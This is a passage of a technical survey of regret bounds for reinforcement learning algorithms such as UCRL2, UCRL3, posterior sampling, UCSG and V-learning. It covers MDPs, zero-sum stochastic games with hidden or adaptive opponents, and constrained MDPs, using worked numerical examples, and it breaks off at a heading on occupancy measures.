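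A year later, Bourel and colleagues compared UCRL3 with UCRL2, KL-UCRL and UCRL2B, using 50 runs on the six-state RiverSwim. They also used a 25-state RiverSwim, a random MDP with 100 states and 3 actions, and two grids divided into rooms. In the grids, the learner starts in one corner, the only reward is in the opposite corner, and a move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. The table also includes their separate comparison with posterior sampling.

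| Test | Year | States | Lowest regret among the optimistic methods | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, changed rewards | 2019 | 6 | UCRL-V | better than UCRL-V |
| Two-armed bandit | 2019 | 1 | UCRL-V | worse than UCRL-V |
| GameOfSkill, both versions | 2019 | 20 | UCRL-V | never recovered from an early wrong choice |
| RiverSwim | 2020 | 6 | UCRL3 | good |
| RiverSwim | 2020 | 25 | UCRL3 | loses ground to UCRL3 as states are added |
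| Grid with four rooms | 2020 | 20 | UCRL3 | very good |
| Grid with two rooms | 2020 | 55 | UCRL3 | very good |
| Random MDP | 2020 | 100 | UCRL3 | good at first, later worse than UCRL3 |

Both papers plot regret as curves, so the ranking of the algorithms is clearer than the size of the differences between them. Bourel and colleagues say UCRL3's initial exploration period is about a tenth as long as UCRL2's. On GameOfSkill, UCRL2 had not finished learning after 16.8 million steps, and KL-UCRL took much longer to learn than UCRL-V.

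UCRL3 also beat UCRL2B, which uses Bernstein intervals too, so part of UCRL3's advantage must come from its other changes. The code that Bourel and colleagues tested differs slightly from the algorithm they analysed because it has a special rule for actions that have always led to the same next state, such as every move left in RiverSwim. Neither paper compares UCRL-V with UCRL3, and each tests its algorithm on environments its authors chose.

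Tossou and colleagues also varied the size of the second GameOfSkill chain, with 50 runs of 2²³ steps for each size. UCRL-V's regret grew roughly with √(DS), and the other methods' regret grew faster. This fits UCRL-V's disputed regret bound, but results on one family of chains cannot establish a worst-case bound.

In 2025, Boone and Gaujal retested UCRL2, UCRL2B and KL-UCRL, all with up-to-date confidence sets. Over 100 runs, each on a new random MDP with 5 states and 2 actions, KL-UCRL had the lowest average regret. They did not test UCRL3, PMEVI-DT or FOCUS, so the comparison does not show which current method works best.

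### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) starts with a prior probability distribution over MDPs and updates it with the data. Before each episode or phase, it draws one MDP from the updated distribution and follows that MDP's best policy. It explores because the transition probabilities of a rarely tried action vary widely from draw to draw. Planning is no harder than in a known MDP.

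In the two-state example at step 1,000,000, UCRL2 chose slow because its confidence set allowed a probability of 0.18 of reaching high, although the estimate was 0.10. With the same data, PSRL would almost certainly choose fast. After 19,900 visits, the probability it draws for slow has a standard deviation of about 0.002, so a draw of 0.18 would be nearly 40 standard deviations above the estimate.

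Osband and Van Roy (2016) argue in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* that better confidence intervals alone would not close this gap. They criticise the use of a separate confidence set for each state-action pair, because the estimates for all pairs can then err in the learner's favour at once, however small each set is.

Their first example has a single action, which leads from a start state to one of 2N end states with equal probability. Half of the end states give a reward of 1 and half give 0. Suppose there are 100 end states, the learner knows the transition probabilities, and after 1,000 episodes its confidence interval for each reward allows an error of 0.3. An optimistic learner adds up to 0.3 to every estimate, so it may overestimate the value of the start state by 0.3. But independent errors largely cancel in an average over 100 states,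 so a comparable interval for the average would allow an error of only 0.3/√100 = 0.03.

The separate intervals form a box, while the region that fits the data is closer to an ellipsoid. The optimistic model is at a corner of the box, which is too far out by a factor of about √S. A similar loss occurs over time. Independent errors at H successive steps add up to about √H times a single error, but an algorithm that is optimistic separately at each step allows for H times a single error.

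In simulations with 1,000 episodes of data, UCRL2's values became increasingly inflated as N grew, while PSRL's stayed stable. This happened even when Osband and Van Roy gave UCRL2 the true transition probabilities. In that test, the inflation came from the reward intervals. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) repeats the criticism but wrongly attributes the poor result with known transitions to the L1 sets, which a learner that knows the transitions does not need.

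Osband and Van Roy then measured learning times on a chain of N states with episodes of N steps, where only a policy that always moves right earns anything on average. They used chains of up to 100 states, ten random seeds and up to ten million episodes. The regret bound for UCRL2 implies a learning time proportional to N⁵, and the rate they conjecture for PSRL implies N³. The measured times closely matched both, so a chain ten times as long takes about 100,000 times as long to learn with UCRL2 and 1,000 times as long with PSRL.

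PSRL's guarantee is weaker than UCRL2's in one respect. Osband and Van Roy prove a bound of order H√(SAT) on PSRL's Bayesian regret, the regret averaged over MDPs drawn from the prior. UCRL2's bound holds for every communicating MDP, including those the prior makes very unlikely.

### The reply from newer optimistic methods

UCBVI reached the optimal worst-case growth rate of regret in 2017 with ordinary planning, and PMEVI-DT and FOCUS later did the same for average rewards. Osband and Van Roy had therefore been too pessimistic about worst-case growth rates when they expected that any optimistic algorithm as statistically efficient as PSRL would probably be computationally intractable. They had pointed to linear bandits, where optimising over an ellipsoid can be NP-hard.

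UCBVI still adds a separate bonus for every state-action pair. It can nevertheless reach the optimal rate because the lower bound itself contains √(SA), since in the worst case every learner must lose reward while exploring each pair. Overestimating a value reduces reward only if it makes a worse action look better. In the example with 100 end states there is only one action, so the learner loses no reward however large the overestimate. The box may still increase regret in ordinary MDPs, which worst-case rates do not describe.

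Posterior sampling seems to be a strong but less dependable competitor to optimistic methods. Osband and Van Roy found that it had a large advantage over UCRL2, but this advantage does not carry over to all optimistic methods or all environments. In experiments by Bourel and colleagues, PSRL did very well in grids, where rewards are rare, but very badly in a random 10-state MDP in which most rewards were far from zero. TSDE, another posterior sampling algorithm, fails on GameOfSkill, and Tossou and colleagues suspect this is because it settles in the region that looks best without properly checking the others.

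### States that no policy can reach

A programmer who defines states as combinations of variables often includes some states that can never occur. In Breakout, for instance, a wall with a single hole in the middle is a valid picture, but a player who starts with a full wall can't produce it.

Suppose the two-state example also contains an unreachable third state, and the learner knows the rewards of low and high. UCRL2 never rules out a small chance of reaching the third state and earning the maximum reward there forever, so its optimistic average reward stays at 1. UCRL2 then prefers the policy that misses the least reward on the way there. Let q be the largest plausible probability that an action leads to the third state. Solving the equations for the missed reward shows that UCRL2 chooses slow whenever

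q(slow) > q(fast) + ½ q(high),

where q(high) belongs to the actions in high. Each q shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so if all pairs receive ten times as many visits, the comparison stays the same. Ignoring the effect of phases, UCRL2 ends up spending about 13% of its steps on slow and loses about 0.025 per step, however long it runs. Its regret is therefore linear.

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* demonstrates the problem in the Taxi environment, where a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The environment has 500 states, 100 of which are unreachable. Over 20 runs, UCRL2's regret grew linearly, even though the experiment used confidence intervals only a hundredth as wide as the theory requires. UCRL2 learned normally once the unreachable states were removed.

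TUCRL addresses this problem by ruling out transitions to unseen states from any state-action pair with more than about √(t/(SA)) visits at step t. In the example with three states, this threshold is about 408 visits at step 1,000,000. The threshold rises with t, so TUCRL eventually reconsiders pairs it has rarely tried. TUCRL learned in the Taxi environment with the unreachable states present, and its regret bound depends on the diameter of the reachable part rather than that of the whole MDP. It assumes the learner starts in a part of the MDP where every state can be reached from every other.

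TUCRL's repeated checks keep its regret growing like √T even when the best policy is clearly better than the rest. The paper proves that this is unavoidable without prior knowledge. If an attractive state is unreachable, a learner with logarithmic regret can try to reach it only about log T times in T steps. If the state is reachable with probability 1/100 per attempt, the learner needs about 100 attempts, which at that rate would take e¹⁰⁰ steps, or more than 10⁴³. SCAL avoids this dilemma only because it receives an upper bound on the span as input.

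### Tasks with a goal

UCRL2 can also learn the wrong behaviour when average reward does not match the task's objective. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks in which the learner must reach a goal at the lowest total cost and then starts again.

In their example, the learner can wait at a low cost or go straight to the goal at a cost more than twice as high. Suppose waiting costs 0.2 per step and going costs 1. The step back to the start costs nothing, so repeatedly going to the goal costs an average of 0.5 per step. Waiting forever costs only 0.2 per step but never completes the task, and after six steps it has cost more than going to the goal once. UCRL2 may therefore converge to waiting. More data would not help, because waiting has the lowest average cost.

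UCRL2 works for reaching a goal when all steps have the same cost. One can set the reward to 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. A policy that needs V steps on average to reach the goal then earns 1/(V + 1) per step, so the fastest policy has the highest average reward. The doubling rule also helps, because it eventually interrupts a policy that never reaches the goal.

UCRL2's guarantee for this case holds even if some states can't be reached from others. The rewards are known and only the goal gives one, so an unseen state cannot look better than the goal. If the goal can be reached from every state within D steps on average, the optimistic values differ by at most D.

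For unequal costs, Tarbouriech and colleagues propose UC-SSP, which first follows the policy with the lowest optimistic total cost, up to a time limit. On the k-th trip, it sets the limit so that, under the optimistic model, the chance of not reaching the goal in time is at most about 1/√k. If it hasn't reached the goal by then, UC-SSP ignores costs and tries to get there as quickly as possible. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of trips, provided every step has some minimum positive cost.

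### Long phases of bad play

Even in MDPs that suit UCRL2, the doubling rule leads to longer and longer phases of bad play, a serious drawback for users who care about performance late in a single run.

In 2023, Boone and Gaujal proposed ending a phase when the current policy's optimistic average reward falls too far below the best one available. This requires the learner to keep recomputing both values, and they proved its benefit only for deterministic transitions. Their 2025 rule is much simpler. If a pair had N visits when the phase began at step t, the phase ends once the count exceeds

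(1 + f(t)) × N,

with N counted as at least 1. The doubling rule corresponds to f = 1. In the new rule f shrinks over time, for example as √(log t / t).

At step 1,000,000 this f is about 0.0037. In the two-state example, a phase in which UCRL2 plays slow would end after about 75 more visits instead of 19,900. UCRL2 would replan repeatedly and return to fast after roughly 6,100 visits, having lost about 1,200 in reward instead of 4,000. It would also come back to slow sooner, so the rule mainly splits exploration into shorter stretches.

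Short phases work because extra data affect good and bad policies differently. Suppose the upper confidence bound for a state-action pair's reward after n visits is the observed average plus σ√(log t / n), where t is the current step and σ is the standard deviation of one observation. With m more visits, the added term shrinks by about mσ√(log t)/(2n^(3/2)), while the average moves up or down by about σ√m/n. The shrinkage exceeds the random movement after about 4n/log t more visits. At step 1,000,000, that is about 15 visits for a pair with n = 50, but 145,000 for one with n = 500,000. A bad policy relies on rarely tried pairs, so its optimistic value soon falls, and the learner drops it when it next replans.

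If f shrinks too quickly, the learner may change policy so often that it loses too much reward moving between states. Boone and Gaujal prove that KL-UCRL keeps its worst-case bound of order DS√(AT log T) if f shrinks no faster than 1/√t. In the earlier example with two equally good states, f = √(log t / t) gives roughly 1,100 phases in a million steps. If the learner moves once in each phase, it loses about 550 in reward, compared with about 42 under the doubling rule.

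Boone and Gaujal tested the new rule with UCRL2, UCRL2B and KL-UCRL. On a three-state RiverSwim with a million steps, regret after a switch to exploration grew linearly under the doubling rule and more slowly under the new one. The new rule also lowered average total regret in 256 runs on a random five-state MDP. Some long stretches of bad play remained, because the guarantee limits only their expected regret.

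## How does the method work in games against an opponent?

UCRL2 can estimate transition probabilities because they are fixed for each state-action pair. If a second player also influences the next state, these probabilities depend on that player's action too. A stochastic (Markov) game models this situation. In each state, both players choose an action at the same time, and the joint action determines the reward and the probabilities of the next state. In a zero-sum game, the opponent loses whatever the learner gains.

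### The value of a game

Suppose that two gates lead from low to high in the two-state example, and that an opponent guards one of them at each step. The learner gets from low to high with these probabilities:

| | Opponent guards left | Opponent guards right |
|---|---|---|
| Learner tries left | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Learner tries right | 0.20 | 0.10 |

As before, only high gives a reward, and the learner falls back from high to low with probability 0.10 per step.

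If the learner always tries left, the opponent can always guard left, and the learner then earns 0.5 per step. If the learner picks a gate by tossing a coin, it gets through with probability 0.15 whatever the opponent does and earns 0.6 per step. So an optimal policy in a game may have to be random, whereas every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy.

The value of the game is the highest average reward that the learner can guarantee:

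ρ* = max over the learner's policies of min over the opponent's policies of the average reward.

Here ρ* is 0.6, and regret is again Tρ* minus the rewards received. Unlike in an MDP, this regret can be negative even in the long run. If the opponent always guards left, a learner that always tries right earns 0.667 per step, which is more than ρ*. Cravic, Gast and Gaujal (2023), in *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective*, point out that a learner needs only a good defence to keep this regret small and does not have to exploit a weak opponent.

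### Why the learner must be able to escape

An opponent can create traps even if the environment has no dead ends. Suppose two rooms lead off a start state. One gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0, but the learner does not know which is which. Each room has a door back to the start that opens only if both players push it.

If the players cooperated, they could get from any state to any other in at most two steps. But an opponent can keep the learner forever in the room that has no rewards by never pushing the door. As with dead ends in an MDP, no algorithm can then guarantee small regret.

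Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, therefore assume that the learner can reach every state whatever the opponent does. The diameter becomes

D = max over s ≠ s′ and the opponent's policies of min over the learner's policies of E[steps from s to s′],

where the policies are stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state. In the game with the gates, D is 10, the average time to fall from high to low.

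Wei and colleagues also consider a much stronger assumption, that every pair of stationary policies leads from any state to any other within D steps on average. The gates satisfy this too, again with D = 10, but a game in which the learner can stay where it is does not.

### The UCSG algorithm

The UCSG algorithm ("upper confidence stochastic game") extends UCRL2 to games. The learner sees the opponent's actions and is assumed, for simplicity, to know the rewards. In these average-reward results, A is the number of joint actions, which is 4 in the game with the gates. UCSG takes S, A and the number of steps T as input.

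1. At the start of a phase, estimate the transition probabilities for every combination of state and joint action.
2. Build a confidence set for each combination. A distribution must lie within an L1 distance of the estimate, and each of its probabilities must also satisfy separate Bernstein-type limits.
3. Find the plausible game, and the learner's policy in it, that promise the highest average reward against the worst possible opponent.
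4. Follow this policy until the doubling rule, applied to these combinations, ends the phase.

As in UCRL2B, the separate limits matter most for rare transitions. For example, with S = 6, A = 2, δ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, if the learner has not observed a particular next state in 1,142 visits, the separate limits lower that state's highest plausible probability from 0.17 to 0.02.

The L1 width after these visits is 0.33, compared with 1.00 for UCRL2, partly because Wei and colleagues sum failure probabilities over phases instead of visit counts. Summing over phases is not strictly enough, since the number of visits at the start of a phase depends on earlier data. Covering every count up to T would raise the width to about 0.42 but would not change how fast the regret grows.

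Step 3 uses maximin extended value iteration. For every joint action, the algorithm first finds the plausible distribution with the highest expected next value. These results form a table with one row per learner action and one column per opponent action, which is a one-step game. The update is

new v(s) = (1 − α) × val{ r(s,a,b) + max over p in P(s,a,b) of Σ p(s′) v(s′) } + α v(s),

where a and b are the two players' actions and val is the value of the one-step game. The constant α, between 0 and 1, keeps the values from cycling. The learner thus chooses the model as well as its own action, and the opponent then replies within that model. UCSG is optimistic about the environment but pessimistic about the opponent.

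This combination works because an opponent can exploit a mistake in the model only by revealing it. Suppose that the learner knows all but one of the probabilities in the game with the gates. It has rarely tried left when the opponent was guarding left, so its data are still consistent with a success probability of 0.16 there, when the true value is 0.10. The best policy in the optimistic game tries left with probability 5/7. In that game, it would succeed with probability 0.171 against any opponent and earn an average reward of 0.632.

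If the opponent guards right, the learner does earn 0.632 per step, more than the value of the game. If the opponent guards left, the learner earns only 0.5625, but five out of seven attempts then provide data on the probability that is wrong in the model, so the error shrinks.

### What breaks in the regret proof

UCRL2's proof limits the effect of model errors by showing that the optimistic values of any two states differ by at most D, since a learner in a bad state could travel to a good one. In a game, this bound still holds if the opponent plays its best reply to the learner's policy in the optimistic model. A real opponent may play differently, and the bias under the policies actually played can then have a much larger span.

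Suppose a learner can always walk between two rooms in a single step, so D = 1. The first room gives a reward of ½. The second gives ½ if the opponent defends it and 1 if not. Against an opponent that defends, the rooms are equally good, so one optimal policy for the learner is to stay where it is. Suppose also that staying fails with probability 1/1000 per step, which moves the learner to the other room.

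If the opponent never defends, a learner that follows this policy expects ½ ÷ (1/1000 + 1/1000) = 250 more total reward from the second room than from the first. The span is 250 times D. The opponent's mistake only helps the learner, but a proof that multiplies model errors by this span gives a bound that is far too large.

### An imagined opponent

The opponent may also change its behaviour at every step, so play against it may have no long-run average reward or bias. In their proof, Wei and colleagues replace this opponent with an imagined one that has a fixed policy. After a phase ends, they set that policy in each state to the average of the real opponent's action probabilities over all visits to the state. If the real opponent guarded left with probabilities 1, ½ and 0 on three visits to low, the imagined opponent guards left with probability ½ there.

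The regret of a phase then splits into four parts:

- The value of the game minus the average reward that the optimistic model promises against its worst opponent. Optimism keeps this below 1/√t per step, where t is the step at which the phase starts.
- The promise against the worst opponent minus the promise against the imagined one, which is never positive.
- The difference between the optimistic model and the true game when the learner plays the imagined opponent. This is the model error.
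- The true average reward against the imagined opponent minus the rewards received, which is mostly luck.

The model error again depends on the span of the bias, which is at most the longest average travel time between two states. Under the stronger assumption, average travel times in the true game never exceed D, whatever the players do. If every transition probability under the two policies in the optimistic model is within 1/(8DS²) of its true value, average travel times in that model are at most twice as long, so the span is at most 2D.

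In some phases the model is not yet accurate enough, or the phase is too short for the imagined opponent to represent the real one. The proof allows for a loss of every reward in these phases, which last Õ(D³S⁵A) steps in total. The result is a regret of

Õ(D³S⁵A + DS√(AT)).

The second term has the same form as UCRL2's bound, but the first can be larger for a long time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term is about 31 million for S = 6, A = 4 and D = 10, and the second exceeds it only after 67 billion steps.

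### Cutting time into blocks

Under the weaker assumption, some pairs of policies may never reach certain states, so travel times under the players' actual policies have no upper bound. Wei and colleagues therefore divide the run into blocks of H steps and treat each block as a separate short game. Within a block, no value exceeds H, whatever the opponent does. The blocks are used only in the proof, so the algorithm does not change.

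Two parts of the regret depend on H. The total reward in a short game that starts in a bad state can be up to D below H times the average reward. Over T/H blocks, this adds at most TD/H. The model error over all blocks is of order S√(HAT). It grows with √H instead of H because the proof bounds the total variance within a block, as in the episodic setting.

The following figures are for a billion steps, with S = 6, A = 4 and D = 10.

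| Block length H | Cost of cutting, TD/H | Model error, S√(HAT) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 3.8 million | 103.8 million |
| 886 | 11.3 million | 11.3 million | 22.6 million |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 37.9 million | 38.9 million |

Setting the two costs equal gives H^(3/2) = D√T/(S√A), and therefore

H = (D²T/(S²A))^(1/3).

Inserting this into TD/H gives a regret of

Õ((DS²AT²)^(1/3)).

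The regret now grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. UCSG is still a large improvement on R-Max, which also works against arbitrary opponents. By Wei and colleagues' conversion, R-Max needs on the order of D³S²A/ε⁶ steps to come within ε of the game's value, while UCSG needs on the order of DS²A/ε³.

### Posterior sampling and Q-learning

*Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling* (Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar, 2021) removes the need for blocks. At the start of each phase, its algorithm, PSRL-ZSG, draws a game from the posterior distribution and plays an equilibrium policy for it, meaning one that guarantees the value of the drawn game. A phase ends when some visit count has doubled, or when the phase is one step longer than the previous one.

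The proof uses the values v of the drawn game's equilibrium. If the learner plays its equilibrium policy, then for every action b of the opponent

ρ ≤ r(s,b) + Σ p(s′|s,b) v(s′) − v(s),

where ρ is the value of the drawn game, and r and p are averages over the learner's own random choice. In low, with the gates, the right-hand side is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 whichever gate the opponent guards. The inequality holds at every step even if the opponent keeps changing its policy, so the proof needs neither an imagined opponent nor the bias under the opponent's actual play. In the example with the two rooms, the equilibrium values are equal, and the span of 250 never appears.

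Under the weaker assumption, and with a known limit c on the span of the equilibrium values, the Bayesian regret is at most Õ(cS√(AT)) against any opponent.

The inequality does not depend on posterior sampling. UCSG's optimistic values also satisfy it, up to the planning tolerance, and Wei and colleagues prove that the span of these values is at most D. The rest of UCRL2's proof should then apply, giving UCSG a regret of Õ(DS√(AT)) under the weaker assumption too. If so, the T^(2/3) growth is due to the 2017 proof rather than the algorithm.

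Cravic and colleagues' DONQ-learning ("decentralized optimistic Nash Q-learning") saves memory by storing one optimistic value for each combination of state and joint action instead of a transition model. For 1,000 states and 100 joint actions, it needs 100,000 values, while a full transition model has 100 million probabilities. "Decentralized" means that the algorithm controls only one player.

DONQ-learning needs a known upper bound on the diameter. Its expected regret grows like T^(2/3), while the guarantee that holds with high probability grows like T^(3/4). They differ because random fluctuations in play against weak opponents cancel out on average but not in every run.

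The last column compares the bounds for a billion steps with S = 6, A = 4 and D = c = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Assumption | Order of the regret bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSG | every pair of policies reaches every state | D³S⁵A + DS√(AT) | 35 million |
| UCSG | learner can reach every state | (DS²AT²)^(1/3) | 11 million |
| PSRL-ZSG | learner can reach every state | cS√(AT), Bayesian | 4 million |
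| DONQ-learning | learner can reach every state | D(SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3), expected | 29 million |

If the game restarts after every H steps, no opponent can trap the learner for longer than one episode, so the diameter no longer matters. Yueh, Zhao and colleagues prove in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) that posterior sampling then has an expected regret of order HS√(ABHK) over K episodes, up to logarithmic factors. From here on, A counts only the learner's actions and B counts the opponent's. The bound holds against any opponent whose actions the learner can see.

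### Learning through self-play

In self-play, the algorithm controls both players and tries to find good policies for each. This makes exploration easier because the second player can help collect data. In the self-play version of UCSG, for example, the opponent plays an optimistic best reply to the learner's policy, which provides data on the replies that could hurt that policy most.

Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, measure regret by how much each player's policy could lose to a perfect reply. In each episode, they take the most any learner could earn against the opponent's policy and subtract the least the learner's policy could earn against any opponent. In the game with the gates, suppose the learner always tries left and the opponent always guards left. A perfect reply to the opponent earns 0.667 per step, and a perfect reply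 to the learner holds the learner to 0.5, so the gap is 0.167. If both players choose by tossing a coin, the gap is zero.

VI-ULCB extends UCBVI to two players. It computes an upper estimate of the value of every joint action for the player who wants a high reward, and a lower estimate for the player who wants a low one. Each player's best action depends on what the other does, so VI-ULCB finds an equilibrium of the one-step game in which each player uses its own table of estimates.

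VI-ULCB has regret Õ(√(H³S²ABT)) over T steps. But its upper and lower value tables define a game that is not zero-sum, and finding an equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Bai and Jin also give a method that runs in polynomial time by exploring first and exploiting afterwards, but its regret grows like T^(2/3). *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) introduced Nash-VI, which also plans with bonuses on an estimated model, but runs in polynomial time and needs fewer samples than VI-ULCB.

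Bai and Jin's lower bound contains A + B instead of AB, where A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players. If each player has 100 actions, the sum is 200 and the product is 10,000. An algorithm that estimates the result of every joint action can hardly avoid a dependence on the product. V-learning avoids it because each player learns only the values of states and which of its own actions work well. This also makes V-learning useful when a player cannot see the other's actions.

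### When the opponent's actions are hidden

If the learner in state low cannot see which gate the opponent is guarding, it may find that left works in 10% of its attempts, then in 20%, then in 15%. It cannot recover the four probabilities in the table from any amount of such data, so it cannot build a UCSG-style confidence set for each joint action.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that hidden actions also rule out an ambitious benchmark. External regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight, given what the opponent did in each episode. For every algorithm there is a game with at most two states per step and two learner actions in which this regret is at least of order

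min(√(2^H K), K).

The game works like a combination lock with H secret bits. At each step, the learner is in a state labelled 0 or 1 and has to choose the action that fits both the label and the secret bit. The right action leads to one label and the wrong action to the other, but the opponent reassigns the labels at random in every episode, so the next label looks like a fair coin toss whichever action the learner takes. The learner can tell whether all H choices were right only from the reward at the end, so it faces a bandit problem with 2^H arms. For H = 30, regret can grow linearly for about a billion episodes.

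Keeping external regret low can be hard even when the learner sees the opponent's actions. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) shows that learning the best reply to a fixed opponent is computationally hard if the opponent's choices may depend on the history of play. The proof relies on the standard assumption that the "learning parity with noise" problem is hard.

Tian and colleagues therefore use the value of the game as their benchmark, as Wei and colleagues do. In the lock game, an opponent could change the secret bits in every episode, so the value includes no reward for finding them. Their algorithm V-ol, a form of V-learning, runs a separate bandit algorithm in each state. After every action in a state, it gives that state's bandit algorithm the reward plus an optimistic estimate of the next state's value.

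Ordinary V-learning adapts too slowly to an opponent that changes its policy. V-ol gives more weight to recent data, controlled by a parameter G, and its regret is at most of order

√(GH⁵SAK) + KH/G + H²S, up to logarithms.

With G = 1, the second term is KH, which makes the bound useless. A larger G reduces this term but increases the first, because the estimates use less data. Choosing G proportional to K^(1/3) balances the two terms and gives a regret of order K^(2/3).

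The bound does not depend on the number of opponent actions, so it also covers several opponents who work together. Five opponents with 10 actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but V-ol doesn't need to distinguish them. If the learner can see the opponent's actions, a related Q-learning method by Tian and colleagues has regret of order √(H⁵SABK).

### A benchmark between the two

The value of the game is a weak benchmark if the opponent plays badly. If the opponent never changes its policy, the learner faces an MDP, where regret of order √K against the best policy is possible. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) introduced empirical Nash-value regret. Its benchmark is the value of a restricted game in which the opponent may choose in each state only among the action probabilities it used there in some episode.

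The following benchmarks are for the game with the gates, as average rewards per step in long episodes.

| Opponent's behaviour | Value of the game | Empirical value | Best fixed policy in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guards left | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Guards left in 90% of episodes, right in 10% | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| Guards each gate in half of the episodes | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

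Their method restarts V-learning when it detects a change. Its empirical Nash-value regret is

Õ(min(√K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK))),

where C measures how much the opponent's policies vary and L is the number of times the opponent switches policy. Neither has to be known in advance. With a million episodes, the bound is about 1,000 for a fixed opponent, 3,200 for one that switches ten times, and 10,000 in the worst case, ignoring the other factors.

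### From K^(2/3) to √K

The worst case remained at K^(2/3) until November 2026. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, first shows why V-learning does not improve on this rate. Suppose a state causes no loss for 990,000 episodes and a loss of 1 in each of the next 10,000. If the learner estimates the loss by the average so far, its estimate never rises above 0.01. Earlier decisions that lead to this state then seem to add at most 100 to the total loss, when they actually add 10,000.

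Forgetting old data sooner makes the estimates noisier. If the algorithm restarts after every W visits, slow adaptation causes a loss of about W and relearning causes a loss of about K/√W. The best compromise is W = K^(2/3), where both losses are of order K^(2/3). V-learning with a fixed restart schedule provably cannot do better, even if the opponent changes its policy only once.

The new algorithm keeps a long list of candidate value tables, each predicting the remaining loss from every state. For each table, it learns which actions would be best if the predictions were right, and it uses the results of whole episodes to decide which tables to rely on. In every episode, it mixes the actions learned for the different tables, with weights that can vary from state to state. It chooses these weights so that its predictions stay consistent with the loss of the policy it plays, whatever transition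 probabilities a hidden opponent could cause.

The empirical Nash-value regret is Õ(H^(3/2) S√(AK)) against any opponent. This bound grows with K and A at the best possible rate, but it exceeds the known lower bound by a factor of √(HS). The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 to help develop the algorithm and the proofs.

The algorithm is not practical because the list can contain up to (HK + 1)^S tables. For 6 states, H = 10 and a million episodes, that limit is about 10⁴². Whether an efficient algorithm can reach √K is an open question.

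Appel and Kosoy had already obtained √K in 2025, but for a weaker benchmark. In their definition of the game's value, the opponent sees the learner's current action before choosing its own. Such an opponent could always guard the gate the learner is about to try, which would lower the benchmark from 0.6 to 0.5.

### Opponents that react to the learner

All these definitions of regret treat the opponent's behaviour as fixed, even if the opponent was reacting to the learner. Suppose the opponent always guards the gate that the learner tried most often in the previous episode. A learner that always tries left then always finds that gate guarded. External regret compares this learner with one that earns 0.667 per step by always trying right while the guard stays on the left. But if the learner had always tried right, the opponent would have guarded the right gate instead.

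*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) instead uses policy regret, which compares what the learner earned with what a fixed policy would have earned if the opponent had reacted to that policy from the beginning. In this example, always trying right would have earned 0.5, the same as always trying left.

Small policy regret is impossible against an opponent with unlimited memory, because the opponent can punish the learner forever for the policy it used in the first episode. Limiting the opponent's memory to the current policy and making it always react to a given policy in the same way is still not enough, because its reaction to one policy may reveal nothing about its reaction to another. The learner may then have to try nearly all of its policies. With 2 actions, 6 states and 10 steps per episode, there are 2⁶⁰ deterministic policies, or about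 10¹⁸.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also require the opponent to react similarly to similar policies. Under this condition, and when actions are visible, the policy regret of their optimistic algorithms grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

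## How does the method work when the learner must respect constraints?

A learner often has to keep some cost within a limit while it earns reward. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) gives the example of a battery-powered wireless node that should use as little power as possible while keeping its queue of unsent data short on average. A constrained MDP models such problems by giving every action a mean cost as well as a mean reward. The learner looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost stays within the limit. There may be several costs, each with its own limit.

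Under constraints, as in a game, the best policy may have to be random. Suppose there is a single state with two actions. The first has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the second has no reward and no cost, and the average cost per step may not exceed 0.5. Always playing the first action breaks the limit, and always playing the second earns nothing. The best policy is to play each action with probability 1/2 at every step, which earns an average reward of 0.5.

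UCRL2 ignores costs. In the earlier two-state example, suppose each step in high costs 1 and the average cost per step must not exceed 0.55. UCRL2 learns to play fast, which keeps it in high for 60% of its steps, so it exceeds the limit by about 0.05 per step however long it runs. The best policy within the limit plays fast with probability 4/9 and slow otherwise. Singh and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a similar MDP.

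### Planning with uncertain costs

Suppose the learner in the one-state example knows the cost of the first action only to within 0.1. If it plans with the optimistic value of 0.9, it plays the first action 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the time. The true average cost is 0.56, which exceeds the limit. If it plans with the pessimistic value of 1.1, it plays the first action 45% of the time. This stays within the limit but loses about 0.045 in reward per step.

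Optimism about costs keeps the best policy available as long as the true model is plausible. The learner also keeps trying the first action, which makes its estimate of that action's cost more precise. Once the error has fallen to 0.01, the learner plays the action 50.5% of the time and exceeds the limit by only 0.005.

Pessimism about costs can leave the learner with no policy it is allowed to follow. If the second action had a cost of 0.45 and the learner's estimate were accurate only to within 0.1, the pessimistic cost estimates for both actions would exceed the limit. More data would solve the problem, but the learner needs a permitted way to collect it.

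### Occupancy measures and the linear program

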